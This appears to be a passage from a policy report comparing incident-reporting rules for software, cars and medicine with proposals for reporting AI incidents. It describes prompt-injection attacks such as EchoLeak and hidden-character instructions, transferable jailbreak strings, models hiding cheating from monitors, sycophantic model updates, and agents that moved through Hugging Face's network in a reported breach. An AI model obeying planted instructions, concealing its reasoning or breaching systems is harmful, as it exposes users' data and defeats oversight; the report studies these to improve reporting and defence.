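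The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires manufacturers to report the exploitation of a software flaw in three stages. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation and a full notification within 72 hours of becoming aware. It must send a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available.

Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, on the same timetable except that the final report is due within a month. An incident is severe if it damages, or could damage, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could let malicious code run on users' systems. The Act's preamble gives the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into the channel a company uses to send updates. The company would have to report this even if it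 removed the code before any customer installed it. European lawmakers included potential harm in this reporting duty in the same year that they left it out of the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

The reporting period starts when the manufacturer learns of the problem. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that learning of it from a customer's complaint or a media report counts as much as the manufacturer's own discovery. The duty covers products sold years ago that the manufacturer no longer supports, but it does not require anyone to search old products for flaws. A company that never looks can therefore stay unaware of flaws for longer, and the AI laws have the same weakness.

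#### One report, passed on to others

The manufacturer files once, through a platform that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, operates. According to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, that one report reaches all the appropriate authorities. It goes to the national cybersecurity response team where the company has its main establishment and, except in particularly exceptional circumstances, to ENISA at the same time. The national team must then pass it without delay to its counterparts in every country where the product is available.

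Sharing a report about an unfixed flaw with more recipients makes a leak more likely. The European Commission therefore lets the first team withhold a report in exceptional circumstances, particularly if the manufacturer asks and the information is sensitive. One ground, in the text that Springlex (2026) reproduces, is that an effective remedy is expected within 72 hours. If none arrives by then, the team must share the report, so the rule works like coordinated disclosure among governments, with a limit of three days instead of 90.

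Some general-purpose AI products probably fall under these rules already. A coding agent that customers install is software, and criminals who make it leak files have exploited a flaw in it. A model that people reach only through a website is a harder case, because the Act covers remote services mainly when they form part of a product. Wrong medical advice would not qualify, because no attacker is involved. The duty is less than three months old, so it is too early to tell how well manufacturers comply.

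#### Personal data

In June the attackers take personal records, so the EU's data protection law applies. The customer that held the records must report the breach to the regulator, normally within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights or freedoms at risk, such as the loss of a securely encrypted laptop. If the risk to people is high, the customer must also tell them.

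Two details of this law would be useful for AI. A company that processes data for another organisation must tell that organisation about a breach without undue delay, which covers cases where the organisation with the duty to report does not see the breach itself. The organisation must also keep a record of every breach, including those it decides not to report, and a regulator may inspect that record. Medical device makers have a similar obligation.

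In November 2025 the Commission proposed raising the threshold by requiring notice to the regulator only for breaches likely to cause a high risk. It also proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours. It argued in part that companies spend too much effort reporting minor cases.

#### The unfinished American rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), it will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The duty cannot begin until CISA issues a rule that settles the details, and CISA missed Congress's deadline for doing so.

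CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The law firm Wiley, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, told companies that this gave them a last chance to argue for changes. The rule was still awaiting review on 10 November, when *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that CISA had meanwhile added detail about attackers' techniques to its existing form.

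One difficulty is that reporting duties overlap. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes a panel at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Participants said a single incident at a utility can require reports to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)).

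| | Cyber Resilience Act | EU data protection law | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | The product's manufacturer | The organisation responsible for the data | The operator of critical infrastructure |
| **Trigger** | An exploited flaw, or a severe security incident | A breach of personal data, unless risk to people is unlikely | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment |
| **First report** | 24 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment |
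| **Status in November 2026** | In force since September | In force since 2018 | Awaiting White House review |

CIRCIA shows a risk in Arnold and Llerena's plan to let an agency define which AI events must be reported. More than four years after Congress passed it, operators of power grids and water systems still don't have to report anything under it. That delay is a reason to name at least a few reportable events in the AI statute itself.

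### Reporting a crash whoever was at fault

An agency can also move quickly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, issued its order on driving software in June 2021 under a power it already had, and has amended it three times since.

Under NHTSA's older rules, a manufacturer did not have to report a fatal crash unless a third party had made a claim alleging a defect, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026). The reports came quarterly and did not identify vehicles with driving software. An injured driver who never suspected the software would make no claim about it, and NHTSA would not learn that the software had been running.

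The order replaces the allegation with a circumstance. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash on a public road within five calendar days if two things are true. The driving system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end, and the crash had at least one of these results:

- a death;
- someone going to hospital for treatment;
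- a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag going off in any of the vehicles;
- a tow truck removing any of the vehicles, if the system was an automated one.

The order distinguishes automated systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, from "Level 2" assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed but require the driver to keep watching the road.

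The duty to report applies regardless of fault. If a drunk driver hits the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light and the robotaxi's passenger goes to hospital, the company has to report the crash. Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out a crash in which the software handed control to the driver one second before the impact.

A company also cannot wait until it has confirmed the facts. "Notice" includes news articles, customers' complaints and lawsuits, and a company has notice of an injury that sent someone to a hospital as soon as somebody alleges it. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series. A single report filed 100 days late could in theory cost nearly $2.8 million, which is more than the maximum penalty in California for a large AI developer that fails to report a catastrophe.

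The order also covers prototype crashes on roads open to the public, but not those on closed tracks. The EU AI Act has no equally clear boundary for models that escape from tests.

#### What NHTSA changed in 2025

After four years of reports, NHTSA decided that it had been asking for some of them too fast and for others needlessly.

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Death, hospital treatment, or a vulnerable road user involved** | 1 day, with an update within 10 days | 5 days; update only if there is important new information |
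| **Tow-away and no other listed result** | 5 days for both kinds of system | 5 days for automated systems; not reportable for Level 2 |
| **Lesser crashes of automated vehicles** | All, monthly | Monthly if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle hit something or crashed alone |
| **Several companies involved in one crash** | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |
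| **A month with nothing to report** | The company files a report confirming this | No report |

The one-day limit required companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, yet NHTSA often began its follow-up several days later. Companies also tended to phone the agency immediately about the most notable crashes. American states with 24-hour and 72-hour rules for AI might consider that a short deadline is of little use if nobody is ready to act on the report. The comparison is limited, though, because a crash is over when the report arrives, while a stolen or escaped model may still be doing damage.

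NHTSA also found that duplicate reports were of little use in investigations and sometimes confused its staff, who could not always immediately tell that two companies were describing the same crash. The same problem would arise with AI if the developer, the deployer and an outside tester each reported the same event. NHTSA's solution lets one company report for all of them, but each company remains responsible for making sure that the report is filed.

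NHTSA now expects about 9,574 reports and updates a year. It estimates that each takes about two hours, for an industry-wide total of 19,208 hours and roughly $2.4 million in labour. The estimate covers only reporting, not the equipment that detects crashes, but it suggests that thousands of short reports with fixed criteria need not be a heavy burden for large companies. In 2026 NHTSA invited comments on extending the order for another three years. Most of the 14 comments it received supported the extension, and it left the rules unchanged.

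### What the crash reports can and cannot show

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to state how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. It warns that without these figures, nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports.

Crash counts alone don't show which driving system is safer, because they don't account for how far or where each system was used. Suppose one carmaker reports 400 crashes and its customers drove 2 billion miles with the system on, while another reports 20 crashes and its customers drove 40 million miles. The first has 20 times as many crashes but a lower rate, at 0.2 per million miles compared with 0.5. Even these rates would mislead if one system ran mostly on motorways and the other in city traffic.

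The companies also differ in what share of their crashes they hear about. Some cars send data to the manufacturer almost immediately after an airbag goes off. Others send nothing, and the manufacturer learns of the crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. If the second carmaker in the example hears of one crash in three, its true rate is 1.5 per million miles, and the better-equipped company looks worse because it learns of more of its crashes. AI developers that detect more of their incidents would look worse for the same reason.

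Tesla files about 85% of all reports on Level 2 systems, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert accepts that this may reflect how much people use Tesla's systems, but still finds the rising monthly count worrying. Without mileage data, readers can't tell how much of the rise comes from more driving.

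The reports are better at drawing attention to particular failures. When NHTSA investigated whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software was breaking traffic laws, for example by mishandling signals and lane markings, it cited 14 reports filed under the order, 62 complaints and four media reports. A car that runs a red light and hits nothing produces no crash report, however dangerous the fault, so NHTSA still depended on people who chose to complain about such near misses.

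#### Blank narratives and late reports

Each report includes a written account of the crash. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential this account, the software version, and whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for. NHTSA tells them to limit such requests to specific information. Lambert found that Tesla had blacked out 99.9% of its accounts, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none.

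NHTSA can still investigate because it can read the full text, but the redactions stop outsiders from checking its work. Lambert has been matching the remaining details, such as the city, month and time of day, with local news about fatal accidents. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further matches in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

Some crash reports have also been late. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla because the company had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. Most had been due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash, and many arrived in a single batch. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed (NHTSA, 2025; Claims Journal, 2025).

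The questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) show several ways that crash reporting can fail. NHTSA asked Tesla for a chronology of system outages since 2021, details of a vehicle component that may have failed to transmit data, and an explanation of how the company handles lawsuit allegations that its own data do not confirm. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash, described in a newspaper article, that killed four people.

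If a company's duty starts when it receives notice, a broken data link can delay the duty for months even if nobody means to hide anything. The same would be true for an AI developer whose logging failed. NHTSA could still see the delays because the form records both when the crash happened and when the report arrived. New York's reporting form for AI must also include the date of the incident, but it does not have to include the date the developer learned of it, which determines whether a report is late.

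### Could a circumstance replace cause for AI?

A circumstance is an attractive trigger for reporting AI incidents because the cause is so often in doubt. A developer would have to report a patient's death even if nobody had yet decided whether a chatbot's answer led to it. But the circumstance has to be rare among events that have nothing to do with AI, and many of the obvious choices for chatbots are common in such events.

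If 5 in every 1,000 ChatGPT users died each year from any cause, about 77,000 of the 800 million weekly users in October 2025 would die within a week of using it. A rule that required a report of every death within a week of a conversation would make the few relevant cases hard to find. The driving order avoids this problem because its window is 30 seconds, and people seldom crash in any given 30 seconds.

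This approach suits agents better than chatbots. A law could require a report when an organisation loses data or an important service fails, and an AI agent had permission to change the affected system in the hour before. Logs can usually establish these facts. The agent may turn out not to have caused the harm, as with the robotaxi at the red light, but the regulator would have the report while the evidence still existed. For chatbots, a narrower trigger might work, such as a suicide after the developer's own classifier had flagged the person's conversations, though the developer often would not learn of the death.

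### The proposal for reporting flaws in AI models

All the duties above apply to companies, but outsiders also find many flaws in AI models and often have nowhere suitable to report them. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed a system for these reports modelled on software security. They use "flaw" more broadly than security researchers use "vulnerability", to include unsafe or discriminatory behaviour that can occur without an attacker.

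A standard report form would have fields for the model and version, the behaviour, how to reproduce it, which policy or expectation it violates, and whom it could affect. Other fields would depend on the kind of flaw. A report of harm that has already occurred would describe what happened and to whom, and a report of a security hole would include a working demonstration.

The form has to account for the fact that a model, unlike most software, can answer the same question differently each time, so a screenshot of one wrong dose proves little. If a tester sent the same 50 questions to the pharmacy's model four times each and got the wrong schedule in 14 of the 200 answers, the developer could rerun the test and compare the results with those from the previous version.

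**Legal protection.** Developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which a safety researcher may need to do. The company could close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise not to do either to people who follow published rules of engagement, such as leaving other users' data alone and giving the company time to respond. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, so it can't protect a researcher from a prosecutor or from a third party whose systems the test affects.

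A flaw in one model often exists in others. In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues devised nonsensical-looking strings of text that made small, openly available models ignore their safeguards, and found that many of them also worked on commercial chatbots. Today, anyone who discovers such an attack has to contact each developer separately, and may not know which companies have built on the affected models. Longpre and colleagues propose a coordinating body that would pass the report to everyone who needs it.

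The argument for the proposal rests mainly on what worked for software, not on a trial with AI developers. Software flaw reporting also has a volume problem. NIST could not keep up with flaws in conventional programs, and a general-purpose model can go wrong in many more ways. AI has also made plausible reports easy to write. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for flaws after a flood of worthless submissions, many of them machine-written. Requiring reproducible evidence on the reporting form would filter out some of these, but someone would still have to run the tests.

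Developers and others have since built parts of the system, unevenly. The EU's code of practice, finished four months after the proposal, includes reporting channels for users and suggests rewards for finding faults. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding flaws, published a standard promise of legal protection for AI research, which developers may choose to adopt.

Existing rewards tend to be narrower than Longpre and colleagues had in mind. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could defeat its safeguards on ten questions about biology and chemistry. It chose the participants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such secrecy may be sensible for instructions that could help someone make a weapon, but it means a participant who found an attack that also worked on a competitor's model could not simply warn the competitor.

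The nearest equivalent to shared handling is an agreement to exchange information about flaws and threats, which members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, signed in March 2025. A warning could spread quickly among those companies under the agreement, but the researcher who found the flaw, smaller developers outside the association and the pharmacy that runs the model have no role in it. The agreement also does not require anyone to tell a regulator.

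## Where do the comparisons with medicine and software break down?

Reporting rules for medical devices, drugs and software rely on facts that someone can usually establish, such as what a product is for, which version failed and whether a fix exists. With a general-purpose model, some of these facts are missing, and different companies hold the others. Six differences affect which events a law can use to trigger the duty to report.

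### A malfunction needs an intended use

American device rules define a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A blood glucose monitor is intended to measure blood glucose, so a wrong reading is a malfunction even if nobody acts on it.

A general-purpose chatbot has no such purpose, and people choose how to use it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 survey in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information, twice the share a year earlier. About 72% of those users had used ChatGPT, and only 15% had used a product from a healthcare provider.

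If a reporting duty depends on the word "malfunction", it could cover almost nothing or almost everything that a general-purpose chatbot gets wrong. Suppose a man asks the chatbot about his chest pain and it tells him to rest. The developer can argue that nothing malfunctioned, because it never offered the chatbot as a medical device. A regulator could reply that every wrong answer is a malfunction, but then the developer would also have to report bad recipes and wrong football scores. Some harm also involves no technical failure. Paeth and colleagues give the example of malicious deepfakes, where the system does what its user wants.

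Drug rules avoid this problem because they base the duty to report on the harm. If a drug damages a patient's liver, the company may have to report the case even though the drug did not malfunction, and even if the doctor prescribed it for a purpose not on its label. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise argues that adverse event reporting can reveal new sources of risk without regulators having to specify the harms in advance. The American state laws lose much of this advantage because they list the means through which a catastrophe must occur.

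A trigger based on harm still comes too late for the man with chest pain. To catch dangerous answers earlier, a law could define a malfunction by the purpose a deployer gives the model. If a pharmacy invites customers to ask its chatbot about doses, answering those questions is an intended use, so a wrong dose is a malfunction. For a chatbot with no such purpose, the nearest substitute is the developer's published rules for the model's behaviour, though the developer can weaken them.

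### Harm that depends on a person's decision

A chatbot usually harms people through what they do after reading its answers, whereas an infusion pump that delivers ten times the correct dose harms the patient directly. Mengesha and colleagues describe news reports of people, often teenagers, who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots over thousands of messages. Lawsuits allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. Gomez and colleagues found that, for a single interaction, nobody can say whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

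If a law requires a report only when the model "led to" a death, then in almost any case of this kind a developer can doubt in good faith that it has to report.

Cause is easier to establish for a large group than for one person. Suppose a developer randomly gives 100,000 users an old version of its model and another 100,000 a new version. Over the next month, 120 people in the first group and 200 in the second stop taking a prescribed drug without asking a doctor. The new version probably accounts for about 80 of the 200 cases, although nobody can tell which ones. The developer could report the excess without proving the cause of any single case. But it would first have to learn what its users did, and it could not ethically run the experiment with a version it already believed to be dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats randomised trials and large studies as complements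 to incident reports.

The law can allow for uncertainty about individual cases. Paeth and colleagues describe a scheme that labels each fact about an incident "known" or "potential", so that editors can change the label when they learn more. The words "may have" in the American device rule also allow for uncertainty. Paeth and colleagues add that incident reports are collected in aviation and cybersecurity despite similar uncertainty.

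### Failures that do not repeat on demand

A manufacturer can often test a faulty pump after a hospital returns it, and a programmer can often make a bug reappear by repeating the same steps in the same version of the software. But a language model usually selects its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question safely many times and dangerously once.

Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose in 1 of every 1,000 answers. An investigator who asks the question 200 times has an 82% chance (0.999^200) of seeing no dangerous answer. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the investigator would need to ask the question about 3,000 times. If users asked it 100,000 times a day, the model would recommend a dangerous dose about 100 times a day.

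The cause can also be hard to isolate. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined to cause it. An investigator who tested each change separately might have found nothing wrong.

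Agents make failures even harder to reproduce. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent combines tools, data and other agents while it works. The combination that caused a failure may never have existed during testing, and every component may work properly by itself.

Engineers may also remove the faulty version before anyone understands what went wrong. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined severe incidents at Microsoft. Code bugs caused 21.5% of them, but changes to code resolved only 7.6%. In 15.2% of cases, engineers restored the service by going back to an earlier version or configuration. Doing so is sensible in an emergency, but it can leave investigators without the system that failed.

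A duty to report should therefore not depend on whether the developer can reproduce the failure. Under a recurrence test like the one for medical devices, one dangerous answer in the logs could be enough to require an assessment. A later report could give the failure rate and the number of attempts, if the developer had kept the old version of the model.

### Counting harm without counting use

Drug regulators can often estimate how many patients took a drug from sales or prescriptions. Chatbot developers hold most of the equivalent data but publish little of it. Mengesha and colleagues tried to supply the missing data for conversations in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm. They counted a reply as harmful if it encouraged thoughts of either or failed to discourage them.

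| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching entries in the AI Incident Database** | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| **Estimated conversations on the subject** | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| **Estimated conversations with a harmful reply** | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| **Share with a harmful reply** | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The estimates suggest that each conversation became less likely to be harmful, although the total number of harmful conversations grew. Someone who looked only at the database would instead conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous.

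These estimates are fragile because Mengesha and colleagues had to apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. They also assumed that the share of users having such conversations each week stayed at 0.15% throughout both years. The fall from 60% to 33% comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models. From those tests, the researchers inferred that ChatGPT replied badly 60% of the time until July 2025 and 8% of the time from October. The tests used "challenging" conversations, so the totals are too high if chatbots handle ordinary ones better. The researchers calculated a probability of only 59% that use grew while harm per conversation fell.

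A threshold based on the number of reports would penalise the most popular products, as it would with car crashes. Using a rate instead would be fairer, but outsiders could not check the rate.

Mengesha and colleagues reply that epidemiologists also rarely know how many people have been exposed to a disease. Comparing two periods with the same method cancels out any bias that stays constant. Press attention varies, so the method works better with surveys and company data than with news reports. A law could also require developers to state the relevant amount of use in each report. That would help less with deliberate misuse, because attackers do not identify themselves. The researchers could not determine a trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

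### Who notices the failure?

A surgeon whose stapler jams sees the device, the patient and the injury at the same time. With a chatbot, as in the pharmacy example, this knowledge is split among the developer, the deployer and the people who see the harm.

Automatic monitoring does not solve this problem. Chen and colleagues found that people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported in the generative AI services, compared with 3.8% in the other services.

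The 38.3% figure is limited evidence about harm. It comes from Microsoft alone, between June 2020 and February 2024, and "people" includes the company's own engineers as well as its customers. Almost half the AI services were still in development or preview, which partly explains the weak monitoring. Most of the severe incidents were slow services or failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or faulty content filters. Monitors should be better at detecting a slow service than a plausible but dangerous answer, so people probably report a larger share of incidents involving harmful advice, though this study did not measure that share.

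A duty that starts when the developer becomes aware of harm depends on other people telling the developer. Even combining every developer's records would not always be enough to detect harm. Gomez and colleagues point out that a Russian influence campaign was uncovered through intelligence analysis, journalism and independent audits, and that the AI companies' data would not have revealed the pattern.

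Information about incidents is scattered in other industries too. Wei and Heim compare AI with pesticides, where farm workers, poison control centres, hospitals, laboratories and government agencies contribute to reporting. Most reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reach the US Federal Aviation Administration through one central system, but at least ten other sources contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7% that others filed. According to one estimate, the agency learns of 91% of these collisions.

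An AI regulator could likewise accept reports from developers, deployers, doctors and the public, and combine those about the same event. But it should not expect to hear of 91% of incidents, because someone who follows bad advice may never learn that it was bad, whereas a pilot or mechanic can often tell that an aircraft has hit a bird.

### Flaws that a patch may not remove

Coordinated disclosure of software flaws relies on the company being able to produce a fix while the researcher keeps the details private. A weakness in a language model can be harder to fix because the model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. A sentence in an email can therefore act as a command.

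This happened with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, and it has a number in the public CVE list like other software flaws. Pustozerova and colleagues also list a later flaw, ShareLeak, in Copilot Studio, another Microsoft product. The two flaws fit the view that a patch can block one attack and leave others possible, though they do not prove that the underlying weakness is permanent.

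Chen and colleagues give a smaller example. An attacker could hide instructions in characters that a model can read but people can't see. Microsoft's engineers responded by deleting those characters from users' requests, which blocked one way to hide instructions but didn't change how the model treats them.

If a flaw has no reliable fix, publishing its details can help attackers for much longer than the usual few weeks or months. The Cyber Resilience Act's deadline for a final report depends on a fix or other corrective measure, so it would never arrive if there were none. A rule for AI would need a fixed date for a full report, followed by regular updates while the flaw remained unresolved.

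The evidence for this difference is mostly individual cases, and companies can often limit the damage even when they cannot correct the model. Pustozerova and colleagues cite security researchers who would treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce restrictions in the system around it. If that system blocks an agent from sending files to unknown addresses, a malicious email cannot make the agent do so. An incident report could describe such restrictions as the corrective measure.

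### What investigators need when an agent fails

Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups, which they apply to EchoLeak:

- **System factors** are the developer's design choices. Copilot's software did not filter out the malicious email or block the confidential output.
- **Contextual factors** are the conditions in which the agent worked. An attacker had placed instructions in an inbox that Copilot could read.
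- **Cognitive errors** are faults in how the agent processed information. Copilot may not have distinguished the hidden command from the user's request, or it may have done so and complied anyway. The researchers do not mean that an agent thinks like a person.

Public accounts of EchoLeak are not detailed enough to show exactly why the attack worked or whether Microsoft's fix was adequate. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that companies include some information in every incident report and keep more sensitive records for investigators.

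| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| **Activity logs** | Redacted logs, or parts that reveal nothing private | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including prompts, web pages, written reasoning and actions |
| **System details** | The exact model and system version, public documentation, and settings that affect randomness | Training and testing records, changes made in each version and, for severe incidents, access to the system that failed |
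| **Tools** | Which tools the agent had, their versions and what they allowed it to do | What the agent tried to do with each tool, what the tool returned, whose login it used, and any errors |

The agent's written reasoning can be valuable, but investigators should not assume it is accurate. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. In another experiment, researchers penalised models for reasoning about cheating, and the models learned to hide their undesirable behaviour. Investigators therefore also need a record of the agent's actions to compare with its reasoning.

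Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts about a similar list for attacks on agents. They would also record everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory, because an attacker can plant an instruction there long before it takes effect. Investigators should know who gave the agent its task, whose permissions it used, and how much freedom it had in practice, which is more than its design suggests if a user approves every step without reading it.

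### The privacy cost of keeping logs

An agent's full logs may contain its user's emails, medical questions, purchases and passwords. Developers limit how long they keep such data, partly to protect privacy and save on storage costs. In May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. With a 30-day limit, the record of a conversation may already be deleted when a patient complains about it on day 40.

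From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU AI Act will require companies to keep automatic logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act does not specify that these logs must cover tool calls or changes to an agent's memory. They also warn that six months may pass before anyone recognises an attack that builds up slowly.

EU data protection law works against this, because it requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. Removing names helps only partly. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had tried to anonymise.

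As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep complete logs for a short default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. This would preserve the pharmacy chatbot's conversations if the first complaint arrived before the default period ended. The proposal also allows longer storage where failures are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions. But companies would then keep some of their users' most sensitive conversations the longest.

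Reports can also leak information. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who targets a company because the law will then force it to disclose confidential details. They recommend that standard reports use broad categories instead of free text. But broad categories would leave out much of what explains an agent's failure, so a regulator would still need a secure way to examine the full logs after a serious incident.

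### Where the comparison still holds

Uncertain causes and missing usage data also limit incident reporting in medicine and software, as reports on drugs, medical devices and car crashes show. Regulators still use those reports to decide what to investigate.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that AI resembles medicine and software because companies know more about the risks than regulators do and many risks appear only after release. A company that adapts someone else's model can also create new risks, for example by accidentally weakening the model's safeguards. They recommend compulsory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest, because a broad or vague duty could discourage reporting or produce poor data.

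Aviation's success also depends on more than its reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that specialist teams investigate aircraft accidents extensively, while AI incident databases span many industries and have no comparable investigators. A government could create such a team for AI, but the team would need the logs and system access that Ezell and colleagues describe.

The comparison with medical devices works best when a model has one job. The pharmacy chatbot has a stated purpose, customers the pharmacy can count, and staff who can take complaints, so a rule like the one for devices could cover it with few changes. A general chatbot may give the same wrong dose, but it has no stated medical purpose, and its developer may not know how many people ask it about medicines. For general chatbots, legislators would have to rely more on reports of actual harm and on measured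 rates of dangerous answers.

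## Which failures should developers make public, and which should go only to a regulator?

Most of what developers report under the new laws will stay secret. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), though the state may share them with legislators and the governor, sometimes in redacted form. Illinois's SB 315 has a similar exemption (Illinois General Assembly), and so does New York's law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

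The three states will instead produce yearly summaries of anonymised, combined information. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. SB 53, as reproduced on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the summary to the legislature and the governor but does not mention publication. But the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of due dates, has a space for a link to each summary, so the public will probably be able to read them.

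California's first summary may contain very little. The office must leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. State officials also decided that the Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable, so the summary could omit the year's best-known AI incident. Keeping developers anonymous will also be difficult. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. More companies may have passed the threshold since, but any detailed description would still identify the developer.

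The EU has committed to publishing even less. Article 55 of the AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish incident reports or a yearly count of them. The European Commission has sometimes confirmed whether a report exists, as it did with OpenAI's report about the German wiki, but the contents remain confidential. The code of practice calls on signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this helps assess or reduce systemic risk, but it has no such rule for incident reports.

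From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers whether a developer followed its own safety framework, including its procedures for incidents, so readers may learn that those procedures failed but not what happened in the incident.

### What developers disclose by choice

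The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, looked for voluntary commitments when compiling the 2025 edition of its safety index. It found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may still have had internal procedures. OpenAI told the institute that it had plans for AI safety incidents, with thresholds for escalating them and staff on call.

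Two of the five had made related promises to governments. Anthropic said it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than those at the second level of its safety policy, and Google DeepMind said it would "aim to" share information about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk. Both promises concern what a model can do, so they don't cover accidents.

Developers have been much more open about criminals and governments that misuse their models. The index lists eight OpenAI reports on misuse between February 2024 and October 2025. They name the groups responsible, describe their tactics and give the number of accounts OpenAI banned. Anthropic published similar reports in March and August 2025. These reports are useful, but misuse is also the easiest kind of failure to make public, because an outsider is at fault and the company can describe how it stopped them.

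Accounts of a developer's own mistakes are rarer. After OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, it acknowledged that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour slightly off before release. In August 2026 it published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, a long account of the Hugging Face intrusion. By the end of September it had also notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. OpenAI had less choice about these later disclosures, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

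### Why publish?

Publishing a failure lets people outside the company look for its causes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's August account, that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. Other developers can now ask whether their own staff would have stopped the test, which they could not do if OpenAI had sent the account only to a regulator.

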